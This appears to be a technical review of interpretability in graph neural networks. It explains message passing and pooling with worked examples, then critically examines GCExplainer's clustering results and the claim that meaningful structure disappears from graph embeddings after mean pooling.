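# Disentanglement and interpretability of latent spaces in graph neural networks: accurate classification without identifiable clusters

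## Graph neural networks, embeddings and clusters

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, usually with features attached to each node. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph of atoms and bonds, and a discussion thread as a graph of users and replies. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes these networks as the standard choice for such data. One common task is graph classification, in which the network assigns a class to a whole graph. For example, it might classify a molecule as "mutagenic" or "non-mutagenic".

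A graph neural network converts a graph into vectors, or lists of numbers, and computes its answer from them. Researchers often look for clusters in these vectors to find out what the network has learned. If all the vectors in one cluster come from ring-shaped pieces of molecules, the network has presumably learned something about rings. But a network may classify nearly every graph correctly even when a clustering algorithm finds only groups with no recognisable pattern.

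### One molecule, from atoms to a class

Without its hydrogen atoms, nitromethane can be represented as a graph with four nodes and three edges. The carbon atom is joined to the nitrogen atom, which is joined to two oxygen atoms. Each node starts with a feature vector that records its element, with (1,0,0) for carbon, (0,1,0) for nitrogen and (0,0,1) for oxygen.

The network then updates these vectors by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the general form, and showed that at least eight earlier models were instances of it. In each round, every node $v$ receives a message from each of its neighbours and combines the total with its own vector:

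$$h_v^{(k)}=U^{(k)}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \sum_{u\in N(v)} M^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)},\,h_u^{(k-1)},\,e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ rounds, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{uv}$ holds the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as the type of bond. The message function $M^{(k)}$ and the update function $U^{(k)}$ are learned during training and are the same for every node. Because the messages are summed, the order of the neighbours does not affect the result.

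Three versions dominate the experiments on interpretability. A graph convolutional network (GCN) takes an average over the neighbours, and a graph attention network (GAT) takes a weighted sum whose weights it learns. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, introduced, takes a plain sum and passes it through a small neural network, or MLP:

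$$h_v^{(k)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

With $\epsilon=0$ and an MLP that changes nothing, the arithmetic for nitromethane fits on paper.

| Atom | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | (1,0,0) | (1,1,0) | (2,2,2) |
| Nitrogen | (0,1,0) | (1,1,2) | (2,4,4) |
| Each oxygen | (0,0,1) | (0,1,1) | (1,2,3) |

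After one round, an oxygen's vector depends only on the oxygen itself and the nitrogen next to it. After two rounds, its first coordinate is no longer zero, because information about the carbon has reached it through the nitrogen. In general, after $k$ rounds a node's vector depends on everything up to $k$ edges away. A node's vector after the last round is its node embedding.

The two oxygens have the same surroundings, so their final embeddings are identical however the network is trained. Xu and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind. A network that uses neighbourhood aggregation can distinguish two graphs only if the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can. This older procedure repeatedly relabels each node according to the labels around it.

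Pooling comes next. It combines the node embeddings into one graph embedding, whose length does not depend on the number of nodes and whose value does not depend on the order in which the file lists them. The simple operators work coordinate by coordinate:

- Sum pooling adds the node embeddings, which gives (6,10,12) for nitromethane.
- Mean pooling divides that sum by the number of nodes, which gives (1.5, 2.5, 3).
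- Max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate, which gives (2,4,4).

Sum, mean and maximum discard different information. Xu and colleagues showed this for the step that combines neighbours, and the same reasoning applies to pooling. A sum can preserve the full collection of vectors, including repeats. A mean keeps only their proportions, and a maximum ignores how often anything occurs. A graph containing two separate copies of nitromethane would have twice the sum of a single copy, but the same mean and maximum.

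A fourth kind of pooling, used in DiffPool and MinCutPool, learns how to group the nodes. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a comparison of explanation methods, gives the central step of MinCutPool as $X'=S^{\top}X$. The rows of $X$ are node vectors, and each row of $S$ divides one node's membership among a fixed number of groups. $X'$ has one vector per group, and the network can process these vectors as the nodes of a smaller graph before it pools again.

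The classifier head turns the graph embedding into class probabilities. Suppose it multiplies the mean-pooled embedding by the weights (−1, 0, 1). Nitromethane then scores −1.5 + 3 = 1.5 for "mutagenic", against a fixed score of 0 for "non-mutagenic". The softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, gives $p=1/(1+e^{-1.5})\approx 0.82$ for "mutagenic". The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. It is 0.20 if the label is "mutagenic" and 1.70 if the label is "non-mutagenic".

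Training backpropagates the loss through the head, the pooling step and the message passing, and adjusts all the weights to lower its average. The loss depends on the embeddings only through the class probabilities and contains no term for whether similar graphs lie close together. A designer can add such a term as an auxiliary objective, making the total loss $L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. Some pooling methods include their own auxiliary terms, and the experiments in *Torch Geometric Pool* (2025), which presents a software library of pooling methods, add them to the classification loss in this way.

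### Two latent spaces

Node embeddings and graph embeddings lie in different latent spaces, and "the latent space" of a graph neural network can mean either. Mutagenicity, a standard dataset of 4,337 molecular graphs, has about 30 nodes per graph, so it yields roughly 131,000 points in the node latent space and 4,337 in the graph latent space.

A cluster of node embeddings is a set of nodes, usually from many graphs, whose surroundings the network represents similarly. For example, the oxygen atoms of all the NO2 groups in a dataset might form a cluster. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) shows what a cluster contains by drawing the surroundings of the nodes nearest its centre.

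A cluster of graph embeddings is a set of whole graphs, which is hard to interpret because the graphs may differ in size and in most of their parts. Interpreting the cluster requires finding what they have in common, for example by searching for the largest subgraph they all contain. The clusters may also just match the two classes, in which case they add no information beyond the labels, whereas a division within one class would be informative.

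### Four tools

K-means is the usual clustering algorithm. The user chooses a number $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. This lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their centres, though the result may depend on where the centres started. K-means tends to find compact groups of similar extent, and it returns $k$ groups even if the data contain no distinct clusters.

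The silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. For each point, let $a$ be the mean distance to the other members of its group and $b$ the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which runs from −1 to 1. If the points 0, 1, 10 and 11 form the groups {0, 1} and {10, 11}, the point 0 has $a=1$ and $b=10.5$, and scores 0.90. A common rule of thumb treats an average above 0.7 as strong clustering and one above 0.25 as weak clustering, but high values are harder to reach in spaces with many dimensions. The score also suits round clusters better than elongated or curved ones.

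Two-dimensional projections let people view embeddings with dozens of coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the two perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. The other two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are non-linear and arrange the points on a plane so that near neighbours in the original space tend to stay near neighbours. All three methods lose information, so their plots are more useful for forming hypotheses than for settling them.

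A linear probe tests whether a particular property can be read from the embeddings. The researcher freezes the trained network and fits a linear function $s=w^{\top}z+b$ that predicts the property, such as the presence of a ring, from the embedding $z$. If the probe predicts well on held-out data, the embeddings contain information about the property in a form that a linear layer could use. Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez (2024), in *Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?*, prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe might compute features that the network never uses. However, even a linear probe cannot establish that the classifier head relies on the property.

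### Three properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a latent space "well structured" may mean that its points form clusters, that the clusters match something a person can name, or that separate factors lie on separate axes, which is called disentanglement. The three properties are independent of each other, as an artificial example shows.

Suppose molecules differ in size, $a$, and in their share of oxygen, $b$, both scaled so that the molecules fill a disc evenly when plotted by $a$ and $b$. Three networks produce two-coordinate graph embeddings, and k-means divides each network's embeddings into two groups. The first network assigns each molecule a value $c$, which is 0 for half the molecules and 1 for the rest, and the two halves have the same mix of every property checked so far.

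| Graph embedding | Separate clusters? | Groups that a person can name? | One factor per axis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(20c+a+b,\ 20c+a-b)$ | Yes | No | No |
| $(3a+b,\ 3a-b)$ | No | Yes: small and large | No |
| $(a,\ b)$ | No | No | Yes |

The first network produces two tight, widely separated clusters with a high silhouette score but no discoverable meaning. The second stretches the disc into an ellipse. K-means cuts across the long axis and so separates small molecules from large ones, although there is no gap at the cut and both coordinates mix size with oxygen. The third gives each factor its own axis, but k-means can cut a disc along any diameter, depending on its starting point, so the two groups will usually differ in some mix of size and oxygen that has no name.

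Neither the second nor the third network has clusters, but a linear probe would recover both factors exactly from either, and a linear classifier head could separate small molecules from large ones without error. In the second network, a concept corresponds to an arbitrary direction rather than to a coordinate, and Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) point out in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* that this may happen in real networks too. There may even be too few directions for each feature to have its own, in which case several features share one, which is called superposition.

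### The test datasets

Much of the evidence on clusters and concepts in these networks comes from seven datasets. Five are synthetic, built by attaching a small recurring subgraph, or motif, to a random base graph, so the pattern that decides the label is known in advance. The base is usually a Barabási-Albert (BA) graph, which grows by adding nodes that are more likely to attach to well-connected ones. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero et al., 2022) defines such a ground-truth motif as one that a successful explanation method should recognise.

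| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | One BA graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node houses attached | Top, middle or bottom of a house, or no house (per node) | Known: house |
| Grid | BA graphs, half with a 3×3 grid | Grid or no grid | Known: grid |
| Grid-House | BA graphs with a grid, a house or both | Both motifs or only one | Known: grid and house |
| STARS | Random graphs with one to four 16-node stars | One star, two, or three to four | Known: star |
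| House-Colour | BA graphs with coloured nodes and one to three houses, one of them all blue or all green | Green house or blue house | Known: house of one colour |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules | Mutagenic or not | Suggested only |
| Reddit-Binary | 2,000 discussion threads | Question-and-answer or discussion | Suggested only |

BA-Shapes comes from *GNNExplainer* (2019), which introduced a method for finding the subgraph behind a single prediction. It is a node-classification task on one graph, so its results apply only to node embeddings, not to pooling. The other four synthetic sets come from *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, and each poses a different difficulty. Grid requires the network to find one connected pattern, and its classes have matched average node counts so that size does not reveal the class. Grid-House requires a combination of patterns, STARS requires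 counting, and House-Colour adds node features.

*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) describes Grid-House and House-Colour with the positive and negative labels reversed, which leaves the tasks unchanged. The difference in graph size matters more. That paper's Grid-House has 1,000 graphs averaging 123 nodes, while Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues generated 2,000 graphs on much smaller bases, of at most 22 nodes. Since a motif makes up a smaller share of a larger graph, scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

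Grid-House can also be solved by counting squares, or four-node cycles. In the version that Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues used, the base graphs contain no squares, a grid adds four and a house adds one, so a graph belongs to the positive class exactly when it has five. All their networks exceeded 90% test accuracy, and the best, a GIN, reached 100%. Of the graph properties they probed for, the number of squares was consistently the easiest to predict from the embeddings. This is limited evidence that the networks count squares, because the count determines the label in this dataset, and a network that detected the grid and the house separately could produce much the same result. In one layer after pooling, the GIN also separated grid-only graphs from house-only graphs, which is harder to attribute to the label because both belong to the same class.

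Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary have no planted motifs, and the patterns that researchers hope to recover are informed suggestions. For Mutagenicity, *GNNExplainer*, which calls the dataset MUTAG, points to carbon rings and the chemical groups NH2 and NO2. In Reddit-Binary, nodes are users, and an edge means that one replied to the other. Question-and-answer threads tend to have two or three experts connected to many askers, while discussion threads look more like trees. A cluster that matches none of these patterns might be meaningless, or it might reflect a regularity that nobody has described. On the five synthetic datasets, researchers can check a cluster against the planted motif.

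## Clusters found before pooling and lost after it

Researchers can often find recognisable clusters among a graph classifier's node embeddings, but they have had much less success with its graph embeddings, even when the network classifies almost every graph correctly. This observation comes mainly from one research group at the University of Cambridge, which introduced GCExplainer, a method for finding concepts in graph neural networks, in 2021. In 2026 the group reported that neither GCExplainer nor a later method had found meaningful structure after pooling, and attributed this to mean pooling.

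There is fairly good evidence for clusters before pooling, at least on synthetic data, but the evidence that they disappear afterwards is weaker than the 2026 statement suggests. GCExplainer's layer-by-layer comparison seems to rest on a few dozen graphs, and its network used a maximum instead of a mean.

### How GCExplainer works

GCExplainer analyses a trained network without changing its weights. Magister and colleagues adapted it from ACE, a method for image classifiers that cuts images into segments and clusters the segments by the activations they produce. GCExplainer clusters nodes instead of segments.

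1. Extract the activations. The researcher passes the whole dataset through the network and records the output of each layer. Clustering then uses the last message-passing layer, on the assumption that later layers separate different kinds of node better.
2. Run k-means on the full vectors, without first reducing their dimensions. Each of the $k$ clusters is a candidate concept. The experiments used 10 clusters for most node-classification datasets and 30 for the two graph-classification datasets, Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary.
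3. Show the neighbourhoods. For each cluster, the software draws the five nodes nearest the centre, each with its neighbours up to $n$ edges away. The user chooses $n$. Two steps are enough to show a whole house from any of its five nodes.
4. Score the clusters for completeness and purity, and let a person decide which of them mean something.

The method can also explain the prediction for a single graph. The user looks up the cluster of each node and counts how often each cluster occurs. In one molecule with 53 atoms, the nodes fell into 6 of the 30 clusters, with 33 nodes in a single cluster. The drawings for that cluster showed rows of carbon atoms with hydrogens attached. These drawings and those for the next most common cluster together suggested a ring.

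This procedure never clusters graph embeddings, which Magister and colleagues left to future work.

### Completeness and purity

Completeness measures how well the clusters predict the labels. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, receives only the cluster number of each node and learns to predict the label from it. The completeness score is its accuracy on held-out data. Since the tree cannot distinguish between nodes in the same cluster, it can do no better than predict the most common label in each one. The score is therefore roughly

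$$\text{completeness}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\max_{y}\,n_{c,y}$$

where $n_{c,y}$ is the number of nodes in cluster $c$ with label $y$, and $N$ is the total number of nodes. For example, a cluster with 90 nodes from mutagenic molecules and 10 from non-mutagenic ones contributes 90 correct predictions.

The tree learns from the true labels, so it can be more accurate than the network whose embeddings it uses. *Subgraph Concept Networks* treats model accuracy as the upper bound for completeness, but several of GCExplainer's own scores exceed it.

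Purity measures how alike the subgraphs in a cluster are. It uses the graph edit distance, which is the lowest total cost of turning one graph into another:

$$\mathrm{GED}(g_1,g_2)=\min_{(e_1,\dots,e_m)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}c(e_i)$$

Each $e_i$ is an edit, such as adding or deleting a node or an edge, and $c(e_i)$ is its cost. The minimum is over all sequences of edits that turn $g_1$ into $g_2$. If every edit has cost 1, a square is three edits away from a five-node house, because adding the roof takes one new node and two new edges. A cluster with identical drawings scores zero, so lower scores are better.

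Because edit distances take a long time to compute, Magister and colleagues compared only the three drawings nearest each centre and skipped drawings with more than 15 nodes. The size limit can distort the results. On BA-Shapes with 15 clusters, average purity was 3.455 for one-step neighbourhoods, 2.417 for two steps and a perfect 0.000 for three. Larger neighbourhoods take in more of the random base graph, so they should look less alike. The three-step score was most likely perfect because very few of those neighbourhoods were small enough to be included.

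Purity scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Magister and colleagues' 2022 preprint *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* reported the score of the purest cluster, whereas the GCExplainer paper emphasised the average over clusters.

Jürß, Magister and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody Needs a Little HELP*, objected to purity on other grounds. A single edit may separate two chemical groups with very different effects. If the comparison ignores atom types, three carbons in a row look the same as an NO2 group. And a network may be right to treat different structures alike, for example when the length of a carbon chain makes no difference to the property it predicts. They proposed a measure called conformity:

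$$\mathrm{conf}(c)=\frac{1}{o_c}\sum_{j:\ o_c^{(j)}\ge t\,o_c}o_c^{(j)}$$

Here $o_c$ is the number of subgraphs in cluster $c$, and $o_c^{(j)}$ is the number of copies of subgraph $j$ among them. With the threshold $t$ at 10%, a cluster with 60 copies of one subgraph, 32 of another and 8 subgraphs that appear once each has a conformity of 92%. Only rare subgraphs lower conformity, so a cluster with several common subgraphs can still score high.

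### Predicting a graph's class from one node

Completeness has another problem in graph classification. As Jürß and colleagues explain, the tree still predicts the class of the whole graph from one node's cluster at a time, and the score averages over all the nodes. Many nodes don't carry enough information to predict the graph's class, however good the clusters are.

For example, half of the graphs in the Grid dataset contain a nine-node grid, and the average graph has about 22 nodes. If k-means put every grid node in one cluster and every other node in a second, the tree would correctly classify all the nodes in graphs without a grid, but only about 9 of the 22 nodes in a typical graph with one. Its completeness would be about 0.70, even though the two clusters would be enough to classify every graph.

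This is very close to a score in *Subgraph Concept Networks*, where Magister and colleagues tested a Concept Graph Network, which sorts nodes into concepts as part of its computation, with mean pooling. On Grid, it had a node-level completeness of 70.44% and an accuracy of 98.6%. The match means that the 28-point gap between completeness and accuracy is not evidence that the clusters were missing anything. It does not prove that the clusters were perfect, because less tidy ones could also produce 70%.

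Jürß and colleagues proposed giving the tree the full collection of concepts in a graph, including repeats. This would fix the problem in the Grid example and let the tree use combinations and counts, which Grid-House and STARS require.

### What the node clusters contained

GCExplainer's main results for three of the datasets are as follows.

| Dataset | Prediction for | Clusters | Completeness | Model accuracy | Average purity |
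|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Each node | 10 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 |
| Mutagenicity | Each graph | 30 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 |
| Reddit-Binary | Each graph | 30 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 |

BA-Shapes provides the best evidence that the clusters are meaningful. Completeness rose from 0.612 after the first message-passing layer to 0.752 after the second and 0.964 after the third. Always guessing "no house" would score about 0.43, since 300 of the 700 nodes belong to the base graph. The drawings showed houses, and the clusters made distinctions that the labels didn't require, such as separating nodes on the side of the house attached to the base graph from nodes on the far side.

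Clusters can miss some of these distinctions even when the completeness score is high. Magister and colleagues listed eight positions within a house that they hoped to recover, and k-means on the full embeddings found at most five of them in any one layer. With five clusters instead of ten, completeness fell to 0.810 because the clusters mixed different kinds of node.

The clusters for Mutagenicity were harder to interpret. Several contained rings, and one of these had rings from molecules of both classes. Only one of the paper's drawings of these clusters contained an NO2 group. Magister and colleagues took the completeness of 0.713 as a sign that some concepts were missing and that $k$ should be larger. This may be right, but predicting a molecule's class from one atom would lower the score anyway, because carbon and hydrogen atoms in ordinary surroundings occur in both classes.

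For Reddit-Binary, the drawings showed experts at the centre of star-shaped threads, people asking them questions, and users reacting to a topic. The clusters of askers and reacting users looked very similar, and the researchers told them apart by the class labels printed above the drawings. This makes the interpretation less convincing, since a person without the labels might have seen both clusters as the same pattern.

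Completeness on Reddit-Binary is higher than the network's accuracy. One possible reason is that the score is averaged over nodes, so a thread with 1,000 users counts as much as 100 threads with 10 users each. If large threads are easier to classify, the average will be high. The score also varies between runs because k-means starts from random centres. With 30 clusters, further runs in the appendix gave values between 0.937 and 0.948, so differences of two or three points mean little.

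### The layer results for Reddit-Binary

The GCExplainer appendix also compares message-passing layers with pooling layers, for Reddit-Binary only. These are the scores for k-means on the full vectors:

| Layer | Type | Completeness | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Message passing | 0.924 | 0.923 |
| 1 | Pooling | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| 2 | Message passing | 0.969 | 2.033 |
| 3 | Pooling | 0.429 | 0.000 |
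| 4 | Message passing | 0.949 | 2.825 |
| 5 | Pooling | 0.429 | 0.000 |
| 6 | Message passing | 0.952 | 2.731 |
| 7 | Pooling | 0.500 | 0.000 |

Completeness falls from 0.924–0.969 at the message-passing layers to 0.375–0.500 at the pooling layers, where the clusters predict the class no better than chance.

But in the text accompanying these scores, Magister and colleagues wrote that the pooling layers appeared, in general, to yield a more complete set of concepts. This is false for k-means on the full vectors, the method they recommended, but often true where they first compressed the vectors with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. For k-means after PCA, average completeness was 0.50 at the message-passing layers and 0.56 at the pooling layers. After t-SNE the averages were 0.43 and 0.54, and after UMAP they were about equal.

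A more serious problem is that the pooling-layer scores look like fractions with very small denominators, such as 0.375 (3/8), 0.429 (3/7) and 0.500 (1/2). All 48 pooling-layer scores in the appendix, across every combination of compression and clustering algorithm, equal a fraction with a denominator of 15 or less, to three decimal places. Only about 7% of three-decimal numbers between 0 and 1 do, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Of the 12 scores for message-passing layers without compression, just one does, which is about what chance would produce.

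Each pooling-layer score probably comes from a handful of test graphs. The paper does not give the counts, but the arithmetic supports this. Reddit-Binary has 2,000 graphs, and Magister and colleagues used a fifth of their data for testing. A test set of 400 graphs could produce a score of 0.4275 or 0.4300, but not 0.429.

A shortage of graphs would also explain why the scores are so low. If the test sets had between 7 and 15 graphs, the training sets had roughly 30 to 60. With 30 clusters, the decision tree would have only one or two training examples per cluster, so it would do badly even if the graph embeddings formed excellent clusters. At the message-passing layers, every user in every thread is a data point, and an average thread has about 430 users. The drop from 0.95 to 0.43 may therefore be due more to the smaller amount of data than to pooling.

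In the compressed rows, 35 of the 36 scores for message-passing layers are also small fractions. The claim that pooling layers yield more complete concepts therefore seems to be based on a comparison of two sets of tiny samples.

The perfect purity scores at the pooling layers are no more reliable. Magister and colleagues warned that these averages included fewer clusters. Whole threads had 430 users on average and each drawing was limited to 15 nodes, so very few clusters could have qualified. At layer 5, a different clustering algorithm scored perfectly on both completeness and purity, yet the paper describes the resulting groups as rather impure.

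It is also unclear what some of the pooling layers were. The appendix lists four for Reddit-Binary, but its description of the network has only one, after the last message-passing layer. Message passing cannot continue once the network has reduced a graph to a single vector, so the other three may have been side branches, or steps that shrank the graph without collapsing it. Only layer 7 clearly matches the step that feeds the classifier head. That head is a single linear layer and reached an accuracy of 0.899, so the graph embeddings at layer 7 must contain a good deal of information about the class.

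### The reported absence of structure

The general claim dates from 2026, when Magister and colleagues wrote in the introduction to *Subgraph Concept Networks* that "no meaningful structure is observed in the latent space after pooling". They described this as a common challenge for GCExplainer and the Concept Distillation Module, the layer that sorts nodes into concepts in a Concept Graph Network. They attributed it to mean pooling diluting the signal from informative nodes by averaging it with many others.

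This goes further than the GCExplainer paper, which in 2021 argued against clustering after pooling mainly on the practical ground that users would struggle to interpret sets of whole graphs. That paper did not report that the graph embeddings lacked structure, and it even credited the pooling layers with purer and more complete concepts.

The history of the Concept Distillation Module does not add much. The 2022 preprint called it the Concept Encoder Module. For graph classification, the network averages the concept vectors of the nodes and passes the result to the classifier:

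$$\hat{y}=f\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\Big)$$

where $q_i$ holds the degree to which node $i$ belongs to each concept. So this network did use mean pooling, but the preprint contains no statement that structure is lost as a result. Magister, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Distillation in Graph Neural Networks*, the published version, reported 4.8% higher completeness and 36.5% lower purity scores on average. The abstract attributes these gains to concepts distilled from the latent space and does not mention pooling. *Subgraph Concept Networks* attributes to this work the finding that simple averaging obscures the latent space.

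The 2026 paper also reports new measurements, which are better evidence than the 2021 layer comparison. Magister and colleagues trained Concept Graph Networks with mean pooling on six datasets, five times each. They added a second concept layer after pooling to measure completeness for nodes and for whole graphs.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Node-level completeness (%) | Graph-level completeness (%) |
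|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98.60 | 70.44 | 84.00 |
| Grid-House | 80.40 | 51.63 | 58.50 |
| STARS | 98.87 | 47.79 | 41.53 |
| House-Colour | 99.60 | 55.25 | 46.20 |
| Mutagenicity | 78.77 | 63.55 | 59.44 |
| Reddit-Binary | 90.49 | 69.71 | 61.91 |

The contrast is clearest on STARS and House-Colour, where the networks classified about 99% of the graphs correctly but the concepts after pooling predicted the class little better than guessing, if at all. Predicting from a single node can't explain this result, because each graph has one graph-level concept vector. Results on the other datasets were less uniform. On Grid, graph-level completeness was higher than node-level completeness, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 100%, so some runs may have had quite informative concepts after pooling.

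On House-Colour, the linear classifier head in these networks predicted the class from the graph-level concept vector with 99.6% accuracy. A decision tree that received the same continuous values is unlikely to have scored only 46%, so the tree probably received a rounded version, in which each coordinate is either on or off. The Concept Distillation Module defines its clusters this way, grouping two nodes together if their values fall on the same side of a threshold, usually 0.5, in every coordinate. If so, rounding lost class information that the continuous values retain. That would still be a failure of interpretability, since people read the on-off patterns, but it would not mean that the graph embeddings have no structure.

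### Whether mean pooling is to blame

Dilution could plausibly explain the loss of clusters in networks that use mean pooling. If the five nodes of a house motif carry the signal and a hundred other nodes do not, averaging shrinks the motif's contribution. But both of GCExplainer's graph classifiers, for Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary, used global maximum pooling, and adding uninformative nodes does not shrink a maximum.

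If GCExplainer's graph embeddings really lacked structure, mean pooling cannot be the only cause of the lost clusters. Max pooling could also blur them. The Reddit-Binary network had 40 units per layer, so up to 40 different nodes could each contribute one coordinate to the graph embedding, which may then resemble none of those nodes' embeddings.

Even so, the 2026 experiments offer some support for dilution. Magister and colleagues also trained Concept Graph Networks with a DiffPool step before the final average. Accuracy on STARS and House-Colour was almost the same as with mean pooling alone, but graph-level completeness rose from 41.53% to 99.13% on STARS and from 46.20% to 97.90% on House-Colour. On STARS, DiffPool put all the nodes in one group, so the learned grouping can hardly explain the improvement. DiffPool represents a group by the weighted sum of its members, so this network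 in effect added up the node vectors, while the network with mean pooling alone averaged them. A sum preserves the number of stars, which determines the class.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of using sums rather than means, because the DiffPool network had an additional concept layer, which may have made its graph embeddings easier to round to on-off patterns. The two networks also had practically equal graph-level completeness on Grid, 84.15% with DiffPool and 84.00% without.

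Magister and colleagues explained the DiffPool results differently. Since the network classified STARS accurately with all the nodes in one group, they concluded that it did not need to form interpretable groups, and blamed the lack of additional loss terms to disentangle the latent space. This explanation would apply equally to mean, sum or maximum pooling, because the classification loss does not reward recognisable groups in any of them.

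Teufel and Friederich (2024), in *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning*, had made a similar argument at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, independently of the Cambridge group. Their network, MEGAN, uses neither a mean nor a maximum. It computes several graph embeddings, one for each explanation channel $k$, as weighted sums:

$$h^{(k)}=\sum_{i}V_{ik}\,h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of node $i$ and $V_{ik}$, between 0 and 1, is its importance in that channel. Nodes with low importance contribute little, so each embedding mostly represents the subgraph that the channel highlights. This should limit dilution. Yet Teufel and Friederich still expected that distances in the latent space would fail to match structural similarity, because training arranges the space according to the prediction target. With three classes, they argued, the graph embeddings would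 form three clusters. They therefore added a loss term that pulls embeddings of similar subgraphs together.

Their argument predicts clear clusters that only repeat the labels, rather than an absence of structure. Two molecules that are mutagenic for different reasons would end up in the same group. The DiffPool results fit this prediction fairly well, with graph-level completeness close to accuracy on STARS, House-Colour, Mutagenicity and Reddit-Binary. With mean pooling, the concepts did not even recover the classes, so those results fit the prediction poorly.

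Graph embeddings sometimes have structure beyond the labels. In the Grid-House experiments by Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues, for example, grid-only graphs separated from house-only graphs.

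## Checking whether the clustering method missed the structure

When k-means returns groups that nobody can recognise, the problem may be the clustering rather than the embeddings. The number of clusters, the algorithm, the scale of the coordinates, the layer, the projection and the random seed all affect the result. For the same network trained on BA-Shapes, one combination of these choices recovered six of the eight expected house concepts, while many others recovered none.

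### The number of clusters

K-means merges different patterns when the number of clusters is too small, as it did with five clusters on BA-Shapes, and splits one pattern into several redundant-looking clusters when the number is too large. Going from 10 clusters to 15 on BA-Shapes did not improve completeness. On Reddit-Binary, completeness was about 0.94 with 20, 30 or 40 clusters, and Magister and colleagues concluded that 20 were enough.

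Even with many clusters, k-means can fail to separate groups if some are much bigger than others. The BA-Community dataset joins two copies of BA-Shapes and has eight classes of node. Two of the classes together contain 600 base-graph nodes, and the other six share 800 house nodes. With 30 clusters, completeness was only 0.678, although the network was at least 95% accurate. Magister and colleagues attributed the low score to the base graphs, which dominated the clusters. This is a known weakness of k-means, because splitting a large, spread-out group often lowers the total squared distance more than separating two small groups does.

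The network's performance doesn't show which grouping is right. In *How Do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?*, Lapenna and De Bacco (2025) compared models that predict missing links in Citeseer, a network of 3,327 papers joined by citations. They ran k-means on the node embeddings of a graph attention network, using six clusters to match the six subject classes, and most papers fell into one cluster. Two statistical models with similar predictive performance divided the same papers differently, one into seven groups and the other into many small ones.

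### The algorithm

Magister and colleagues compared k-means with two alternatives. Hierarchical clustering starts with every node as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the pair that adds least to the squared distances. DBSCAN links points that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius, and treats isolated points as noise. For each combination of algorithm and projection, the researchers drew the clusters and counted how many of the eight house concepts they could recognise. These are the best results from any layer on BA-Shapes:

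| Input to the clustering | Concepts, k-means | Concepts, other two | Completeness, k-means | Completeness, hierarchical | Completeness, DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | 5 | 0 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.920 |
| PCA | 4 | 0 | 0.949 | 0.956 | 0.898 |
| t-SNE | 6 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.934 |
| UMAP | 6 | 0 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.964 |

Hierarchical clustering and DBSCAN recovered no concepts because they grouped nodes from the same house, whereas k-means grouped nodes in the same position across different houses. Nodes in one house exchange messages with each other and connect to the base graph at the same place, so their embeddings probably share details that those of other houses lack. With only ten clusters, k-means could not give each of the 80 houses its own cluster.

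However, the algorithms also produced different numbers of clusters. Magister and colleagues set DBSCAN's radius from the range of the embeddings and chose the number of hierarchical clusters from a tree diagram of the merges. With fewer clusters, hierarchical clustering might have grouped nodes across houses too.

Both algorithms still had high completeness scores, because completeness measures only whether a node's cluster predicts its label. If a cluster contains just the two bottom nodes of one house, the decision tree can learn to label these nodes "bottom", but a person looking at the drawings sees only that house and no recurring pattern.

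The scores suggest that many clusters were like this. A house has one top node, two middle nodes and two bottom nodes, so if every house formed a single cluster, the tree could label at most two of its five nodes correctly. Even if it labelled every base node correctly, completeness could not exceed about (300 + 80 × 2)/700 = 0.66. Scores above 0.9 therefore mean that most clusters contained mainly one type of node, even if the nodes came from the same house.

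The two measures also disagree in the other direction. K-means after t-SNE recovered six concepts, but its completeness was only 0.810. Magister and colleagues counted ten distinct groups in the t-SNE plot of the last message-passing layer, four of which mixed nodes from different classes. A person can recognise the good clusters and disregard the rest, but completeness is calculated from every node.

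### Distance, scale and random starts

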